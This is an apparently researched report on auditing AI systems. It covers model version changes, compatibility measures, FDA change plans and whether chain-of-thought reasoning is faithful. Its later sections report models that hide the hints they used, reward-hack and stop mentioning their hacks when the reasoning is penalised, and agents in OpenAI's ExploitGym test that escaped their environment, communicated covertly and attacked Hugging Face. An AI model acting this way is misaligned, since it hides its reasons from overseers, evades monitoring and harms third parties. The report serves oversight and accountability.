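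Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoided the need for probabilities by using prompts that leave two tokens almost tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, much as Qwen did with Feynman's birthplace. After a small change to the model, one token usually wins every time. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size. A customer who logged only the model name in each request would have recorded the wrong model from that day on.

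Resellers make it harder to know which model gave an answer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 research papers that had used unofficial services claiming to provide models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They tested 24 models from three of these services for patterns characteristic of the claimed model, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% correctly, while the versions from all three resellers scored about 37%. Such patterns give only probable evidence of which model is answering, and they cannot show whether a seller meant to deceive. Even so, the 187 papers may contain results attributed to models that the researchers never used. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheaper test for services of this kind.

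### When the provider retires the model

Replay becomes harder once a provider withdraws a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail on Anthropic's own services. By August 2026 the company had retired every model named in its post-mortem. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Opus 3 remains available despite its retirement to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, to developers. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude services they run.

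In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and from then on those of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went further than anything at other AI labs. Anthropic's reasons were mainly about users, research, safety and the possible welfare of the models, but the promise is also useful for audits. If a court asks in 2030 how Sonnet 4 would have answered a certain prompt, the company should still have the model to run.

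The commitment doesn't cover the serving software, the compiler or the chips. If Anthropic loaded Sonnet 4's weights onto its servers today, the model would probably not reproduce the faults of August 2025, because the company has since fixed the software that caused them. An investigator could then learn how the model normally behaves, but not necessarily why a particular customer received a bad answer. Anthropic also hasn't promised to let outsiders use the stored weights, although it hopes to make past models publicly available again.

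Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A bank could use that time to rerun disputed decisions and find out what would have changed them, but it could not do this for decisions that no one had complained about yet.

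## Backward compatibility: checking what an update breaks

When a provider retires a model, a bank that rents it usually has to move to a newer version. The new version may be more accurate overall but still be a worse replacement, because staff have learned which of the old version's answers they can trust, and other programs were built to handle answers in a certain form.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but now makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and keeps relying on it for them.

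### Two measures of what an update breaks

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if programs that worked with the old version still work with the new one. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to AI with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

*C* = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

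Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. Their negative flip rate is a share of all cases:

*NFR* = (cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

Suppose a bank tests two versions of a model on 1,000 cases with known answers. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 930, but 40 answers that used to be right are now wrong.

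| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The compatibility score is 860/900, or about 95.6%, and the negative flip rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. The bank's staff have never seen 40 of the new version's 70 mistakes before.

Flips can occur even if the developer improves nothing. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Each classified about 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2%, with no gain in accuracy.

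### Bansal's experiment with people

Bansal and colleagues studied the effect on people with an online game. Players sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so players couldn't get better at the task itself, but they could learn where Marvin went wrong, for instance on blue squares. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could see the true answer if they gave up any reward for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted all its advice would earn nothing on average.

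Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, Marvin now made mistakes on only some of the objects it had misjudged before, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares, so players could still rely on the advice they had learned to trust. These players did better after the update. For another group, Marvin began to misjudge objects it had previously judged correctly. This group did worse than players who kept the 80% version, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong, and each new mistake they accepted cancelled the reward for four right answers.

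The game was deliberately artificial. A doctor or loan officer knows something about the task, so they might catch some of the new mistakes unaided, though a loan officer who confirms refusals in four seconds probably would not.

Bansal and colleagues also checked how compatible ordinary updates are by training one model on 200 cases and its successor on 5,000. When both were simple statistical models of credit risk, the successor ranked borrowers better but kept only 66% of its predecessor's right answers. The successor kept 40% when the task was predicting deaths in hospital. A model trained on 200 cases probably gets many answers right by luck, so updates between well-trained models may lose fewer of them.

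### Training a model to keep old right answers

Ordinary training takes no account of the old model. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a penalty, so that training minimises

*L* + *λD*

Here *L* measures the new model's errors on all cases, *D* measures its errors only on cases the old model got right, and *λ* is the weight on the penalty *D*. Raising *λ* at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but reaching very high compatibility lowered accuracy more.

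Yan and colleagues tried essentially the same penalty on image classifiers. It reduced the negative flip rate slightly on one set of images but raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on another. Their own method, focal distillation, trains the new model to imitate the old model's outputs, with extra weight on cases the old model got right. They also tested ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. The table gives their results on the ImageNet collection for old and new models of the same design.

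| Method | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| Penalty on lost right answers | 29.34% | 5.72% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
| Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Ensembles did better on both measures but needed about 15 times as many parameters. The old system also had to be an ensemble, so a developer would have to plan to use ensembles before the first release.

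A developer can instead limit how many correct answers an update may lose, which is easier for an auditor to check than a weight such as *λ*. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) sets such a limit for a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions, since the model might also start declining questions it used to answer correctly.

### Regressions between versions of language models

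Concern about such changes in language models goes back to Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly classified numbers as prime or composite 84% of the time, compared with 51% for the June version. The June version also made more formatting mistakes in code, but did better on questions that required combining several facts.

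The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. A model that switches from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" can score much lower without getting any worse at arithmetic, and stray formatting around a correct program can stop it from running. This distinction matters for judging whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but it matters less to a customer whose software expected only code, because that software breaks either way.

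The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted answers that flipped between successive versions of small open models. In one case, the older version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

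| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +19.6 points | 152 of 2,510 (6.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
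| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |

Even the large improvement from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 turned about one in 16 right answers into wrong ones. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which the old models scored little better than the 25% expected by chance, updates turned between 29% and 47% of right answers into wrong ones.

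Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that an answer was about to flip, so that a system could send the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. The best sign depended on the task and the update. Going back to the old model also gives up some of the new model's improvements, so only one of their three trials clearly raised accuracy, by 1.8 points on 164 programming problems. A provider would have to keep both models running and log which one answered.

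*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) also tested commercial models, including Gemini versions from as late as September 2026. The models graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones. Every version received the same instructions. With one set of instructions, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With a second set, which broke each query into a list of questions, the same update raised agreement on both datasets. Customers therefore have to test an update with their own instructions.

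Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0% under the first set of instructions and describe it as a share of the older model's correct judgements. That would be only about 16% of all judgements, too little to explain a fall in agreement of more than 20 percentage points. The figure must be a share of all judgements, which means that the new model lost about half of the old one's right answers. Sheng and Lu, by contrast, use "negative flip rate" for a share of the old model's right answers, so anyone comparing such figures needs to check what each is a share of.

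Smaller updates caused fewer regressions. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of judgements under the first set of instructions went from right to wrong. Returning to an older version can cause more regressions than upgrading. The regression rate was 6.7% when moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 and 21.8% when moving back.

### How far an old audit carries over

An audit examines one version of a system, so its findings apply to the next version only as far as someone has shown that the relevant behaviour is the same. Suppose an auditor found the bank's old model as accurate for one postal district as for everywhere else. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose also that 100 came from the district, that the old version got 90 of those right, and that 30 of the 40 negative flips occurred there. Compatibility is then 60/90, or 67%, in the district and 800/810, or 99%, elsewhere. The overall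 score of 95.6% would not show that the auditor's finding no longer holds, so the bank needs a separate score for each group the audit covered.

The bank's logs can supply the test cases. If they contain the old inputs and outputs, the bank can run the new version on past applications even after the provider has retired the old one. A log that stores only hashes of the text, as Ojewale and colleagues' library does by default, would not be enough.

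Right answers are harder to obtain because the bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. It can count how many decisions changed for those refused applicants, but a person has to judge whether each change is an improvement. The compatibility score also leaves out cases that the old version got wrong, so if the audit found a fault, the bank must rerun those cases separately to see whether the fault remains.

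An auditor also has to allow for chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Chen and colleagues found that the same version could give different answers when asked again, with rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Some of the 2.3% of Gemini judgements that went wrong may therefore be due to chance rather than the update. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash version three times on one dataset and found that overall agreement hardly changed, but individual answers can change in both directions and cancel out in the total. Running the old version twice and counting the answers that change between runs would give the auditor a baseline.

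A small test can also miss rare flips. If an update made 1% of formerly right answers wrong, a random sample of 300 formerly right answers would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no flips. Finding no flips in 300 cases is therefore good evidence that the update made less than 1% of formerly right answers wrong, but only for cases like those in the sample.

### The FDA's plans for changes to medical devices

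The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical devices in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews specified future changes when it authorises the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that the agency has authorised such plans through all three of its routes to market.

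FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan have three parts, and the August 2025 version keeps them. The examples in this table are for hypothetical software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays.

| Part of the plan | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned and how often they will happen | Retrain once a year on new images |
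| Modification protocol | Data, retraining methods, tests with pass marks set in advance, and update procedures | On images kept out of training, find at least 94% of fractures and lose no more than 1% of those the original version found |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and ways to limit the risks | New images may come mostly from adults, so test children's X-rays separately |

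Suppose the original software finds 940 of 1,000 fractures, and a retrained version finds 950 but misses 20 of the original 940. The retrained version passes the first test but fails the second, because it lost 2.1% (20/940) of the original detections. Under the guidance, missing a pass mark can be a deviation from the plan, and a manufacturer that still wanted to release this version would probably need a new submission. However, manufacturers propose their own measures, so testing under a plan would reveal lost detections like these only if the plan included a limit on them.

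The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. If a manufacturer tested each update against only the last version and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, five updates could reduce the share of fractures found from 94% to 89% without failing a test.

The guidance also recommends telling users what has changed, for instance through a version history. A plan may allow different changes at different hospitals, and each hospital's records would then need to show which version it was using. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seek to have it seized.

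Such a plan depends on the manufacturer controlling when the model changes. If the fracture software relied on a model run by another company, and that company could update it under the same name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the software's behaviour could change before anyone ran the tests. The manufacturer would need a snapshot that the provider had agreed not to alter.

### Keeping old records readable

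The 2024 guidance cites a rule that manufacturers must keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. A log's format is likely to change in that time. A log format is backward compatible if new tools can still read old entries correctly.

A tool that misreads an old entry is more dangerous than one that rejects it, because the auditor may not notice the problem. Suppose the bank's log has a "score" field, in which 588 means a credit score just below the pass mark. The bank later uses the same field for the estimated risk of default, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A tool written for the new format would read the old entry as a 58.8% risk of default.

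To prevent this, developers can put a format version in every entry and add new fields instead of changing what old ones mean. They also need to keep every version of the lists that explain codes such as the robot recorder's 0020, because an investigator may need the list from the time of the accident.

Converting the old entries to the new format would break a hash chain, so the bank should keep the originals unchanged and use the converted entries only as working copies.

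## Recorded reasoning: tests of whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and an operator can log it. This record can supply the reason for an answer, which an ordinary log lacks, but only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's real reasons. Researchers have tested faithfulness by introducing an influence whose effect they can measure and then checking whether the model mentions it.

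### Hints that change an answer

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably swayed it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor can't treat length as a sign that the reasoning is faithful.

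Anthropic also tested whether more training, which rewarded right answers but did not grade the reasoning, would raise these rates. They rose modestly and then levelled off. The results were worse when a hint offered a way to earn the reward without solving the problem (reward hacking). The models learned to use such hints more often but, by Young's account, admitted it less than 2% of the time.

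Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, and the hint appeared among the model's stated reasons in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

Young got those figures by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. Young also scored the same cases by searching for telltale words such as "professor" and sending the rest to three other AI judges.

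| Hint | Admitted, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to the word search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

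The gap for the professor's opinion shows how much the result depends on what counts as an admission. A model might write "the professor favours B, but let me check" and then present an argument for B as its own. The word search would count that as an admission, but a strict judge might not. The mention would still help an investigator, who could rerun the question without the professor's opinion.

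DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate that Anthropic found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judging criteria for an acknowledgement were broader, and that the company serving the model may have updated it since Anthropic's test. Because the same name may cover several versions, comparing these two figures can't establish whether the model has changed in how often it acknowledges hints.

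The method also counts some answers that the hint did not influence, because Young asked each question only once without a hint, and models sometimes change their answers for no reason. Of the 5,976 runs with the hint about an earlier conversation, 650 ended in a switch to the suggested option. If 6% of all answers would have changed to a random wrong option anyway, a third of those would have matched the hint by chance. The model would then have had no influence to disclose in about 120 of the 650 switches.

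How often a model acknowledges using a hint can also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These rates determine how much an investigator can conclude when a model's stated reasoning doesn't mention a factor. In a hypothetical case, a bank's language model has refused 1,000 applicants. The applicant's postal district was decisive in 200 of the refusals, and the model never mentions the district in the other 800.

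| Share of affected cases in which the model admits it | Refusals that mention the district | Affected refusals that do not | Affected share of all refusals with no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 196 | 19.7% |
| 39% | 78 | 122 | 13.2% |
| 75% | 150 | 50 | 5.9% |

Before reading the chain of thought, the investigator should put the chance that the district caused a given refusal at 20%. If the model mentions the district in 39% of the refusals it caused, a chain of thought that doesn't mention it lowers that chance only to 13%. If the model mentions it in 2% of them, the chance barely changes. A chain of thought that does cite the district is much more useful, because it identifies a fault that the bank can confirm.

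### Keeping the reasoning as well as the answer

Even imperfect reasoning often contains information that the final answer lacks. In a rougher keyword count, Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases the model referred to the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer.

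Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. Part of it may instead come from the instructions, which told the models to select exactly one answer, because a short reply has little room for an admission. Either way, an operator that logs only answers would lose most of the admissions. If the provider withholds the reasoning, a customer may be able to log only the answers.

### Google's accidental penalty

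A developer can make a model's written reasoning less informative without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's chain of thought. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main figures.

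| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A model can avoid this kind of penalty by giving up the hacks or by no longer writing about them, and here it mostly stopped writing about them. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number that left no trace in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. An auditor who searched the reasoning for incriminating words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

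In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. Google uses the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already warned of the danger in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

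The episode limits what an auditor can conclude from a log that shows no hacking. A model that does not hack and a model that has learned not to mention its hacks could leave similar chains of thought. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning, by design or by accident. The training entries that Ojewale and colleagues propose should include this information.

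Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of a model rewarded for finishing tasks and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If finishing a task by breaking a rule earns 10 points, obeying the rule earns 6, and the monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 20, then breaking the rule earns 8 points on average, so training favours it. Baum argues that training can similarly favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning. This could happen if the model argues in its chain of thought that the rule does not apply, and then takes the higher-reward action. Training would reinforce the argument along with the action, and an investigator would find a sincere-looking justification in the log.

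Some models are also good at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. The ability weakens the assumption that models can't hide things in this way, though it doesn't show that they do.

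### When a model needs its reasoning

The hint experiments may make written reasoning look worse than it is, because a model can copy a suggested letter without working anything out and so has no need to write about the hint. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that when a harder task takes more steps than a model can do internally, the model must use its chain of thought as working memory. The steps then have to appear in text that people can read. The paper accepts that some misbehaviour will escape notice and that changes in training could remove this opportunity to monitor models, and it asks developers to take this into account.

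Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models could hide reasoning that they needed. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, describes one experiment in which a model had to solve a difficult question in one science, such as chemistry, while making its reasoning look as if it were about another, such as biology. A second model looked for signs of the hidden subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed to evade the second model without help.

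Another check is to tamper with the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answers varied widely from task to task. If removing half the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably did not need that half.

Errors of this kind that researchers did not plant also seem to be less common. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions without hints and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way in 13% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned before answering, in 0.04%. In Anthropic's experiment, the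 same Claude model disclosed only a quarter of the hints it used. The two results are compatible because a model can give consistent answers and still leave out what influenced them.

How often a model's reasoning must reveal its real reasons depends on what the reasoning is used for. Baker and colleagues found that an AI monitor reading the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3-mini could catch reward hacking in programming tasks far better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. A monitor can detect that a model is hacking even if the reasoning reveals only some of the hacks. If a model hacks ten tasks and its reasoning has an independent 39% chance of revealing each hack, the chance that it reveals at least one is over 99%. If the chance per hack is 2%, that falls to about 18%. The refused applicant, however, wants the reason for a single decision, and the model may have omitted it even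 if it states its real reasons for most other decisions.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also check a stated reason by looking inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens. Its internal computations showed that it had used a different method. A log of the conversation would therefore contain a correct, complete description of the method children learn at school, but not of the one the model used.

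Internally, the model worked along two paths at once, neither of which involved carrying a 1. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method behind this finding in *Circuit Tracing*. A single artificial neuron is usually involved in many unrelated tasks, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million components called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. To learn what the arithmetic features did, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature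 was active. They then traced which features had contributed to the answer 95. The same features were active in the conversation in which the model described the school method.

The substitute only approximates the model, so such a trace is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing features in the original model. In one test, the model had to work out the year of publication in a journal citation, in effect by adding 36 to 1959. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active again. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

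According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody designed step by step. The model also gave the false description after the answer, so the description could not have contributed to the answer as a chain of thought might.

The researchers found the same problem in reasoning written before the answer. They gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. In another version, without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the trace showed a real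 calculation. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem always ended at the new suggestion, while on the square root it always reached the right answer.

Inspecting a model's internal features can also support its stated reason. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, the model recommended asking about disturbed vision and gave suspected preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, as the reason. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely question changed to one about appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

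These are selected successes on one model from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those they saw only a small part of what the model was doing. In the cosine example, they could trace how the model worked backwards from the suggested answer but not why it paid attention to that answer. They also had a good idea beforehand of what they might find, and an investigator looking into an unexplained failure would not have that advantage.

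### Three routes to an explanation

An investigator who wants to know why a model gave an answer can read its stated reasons, rerun the case with one input changed, or inspect its internal activity, and each method needs different records.

| Route | What it can establish | What it can miss | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | What the model wrote about the facts, its plans and its doubts | Influences that the model left out | The full reasoning and answer, and whether training graded the reasoning |
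| Replay with one input changed | Whether that input affects the result, and by how much | How the input has its effect, and any input that nobody thought to change | The exact inputs, settings and retrieved data, and a working snapshot |
| Inspection of internal activity | Which internal steps contributed, if changing them alters the answer | Whatever the tools cannot capture | The exact inputs, the model's weights and tools built for that model |

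The bank's language model wrote "the applicant's debts are too high", which gives the investigator a first hypothesis. The investigator could test it by replaying the application with lower debts or a different address, running each version many times because the model's answers vary. If the model refuses the original application 70 times out of 100 and the one with a different address 40 times out of 100, the address affects the decision, even though the model gave debt as its reason. The hint experiments and the test in which Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggested answer use the same comparison.

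Replay can mislead when either of two causes would be enough to produce the same outcome. If high debts and the postal district are each enough for a refusal, changing only the address leaves the refusal in place, and the district looks irrelevant. The investigator has to change each input separately and then both together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Stated reasons are useful even if they are incomplete, because investigators can use them to choose which inputs to try first.

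Inspecting a model's internals has an advantage when the cause of its behaviour is not in the input. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to please the flawed systems that grade AI answers, and had penalised for mentioning the flaws. A feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 short test conversations, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. The model often added a rhyme about the task after writing a poem, and suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the chance of this from about 48% to 12%. The model's stated reasons would not have revealed its goal, because it had been trained not to mention the flaws, and no detail of a particular question would have explained the goal either.

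Outside investigators can seldom inspect a closed model, because they would need its weights. Any customer can replay a decision with changed inputs while the provider still offers the same version of the model. Replay also comes closest to the kind of explanation the EU Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A bank that kept only the chain of thought could quote the model's stated reason to the applicant but could not show that lower debts would have changed the decision.

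## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: reconstructing a failure from records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents from communicating with each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. They obtained credentials, private data and four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

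OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked from transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, so they could look for the agents' reasons as well as their actions.

### Early warnings and late disclosure

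OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or disclosed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
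| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator's control of an internal system. OpenAI replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
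| 19 July | A security tool alerted OpenAI to further activity by ExploitGym agents, and staff began stopping the test |
| 20 July | The two companies compared findings, and OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs |

The responders on 27 June already had most of the important facts, since they knew which test the agents came from and that the agents were communicating, but the test continued. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know on 5 July about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. As at Cruise, some employees had information that did not reach the people who needed it, and a more detailed log would not have solved that problem.

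OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face almost by chance. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. Its own investigation had also found the network name of an OpenAI system. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had recorded the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not noticed that they were attacking another company.

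None of the agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. One agent wrote in its reasoning that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It now has AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions and page staff about the most severe cases at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Like Uber's estimate for its revised software, this is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. The estimate also covers only detection, and on 27 June OpenAI detected the activity but let the test continue.

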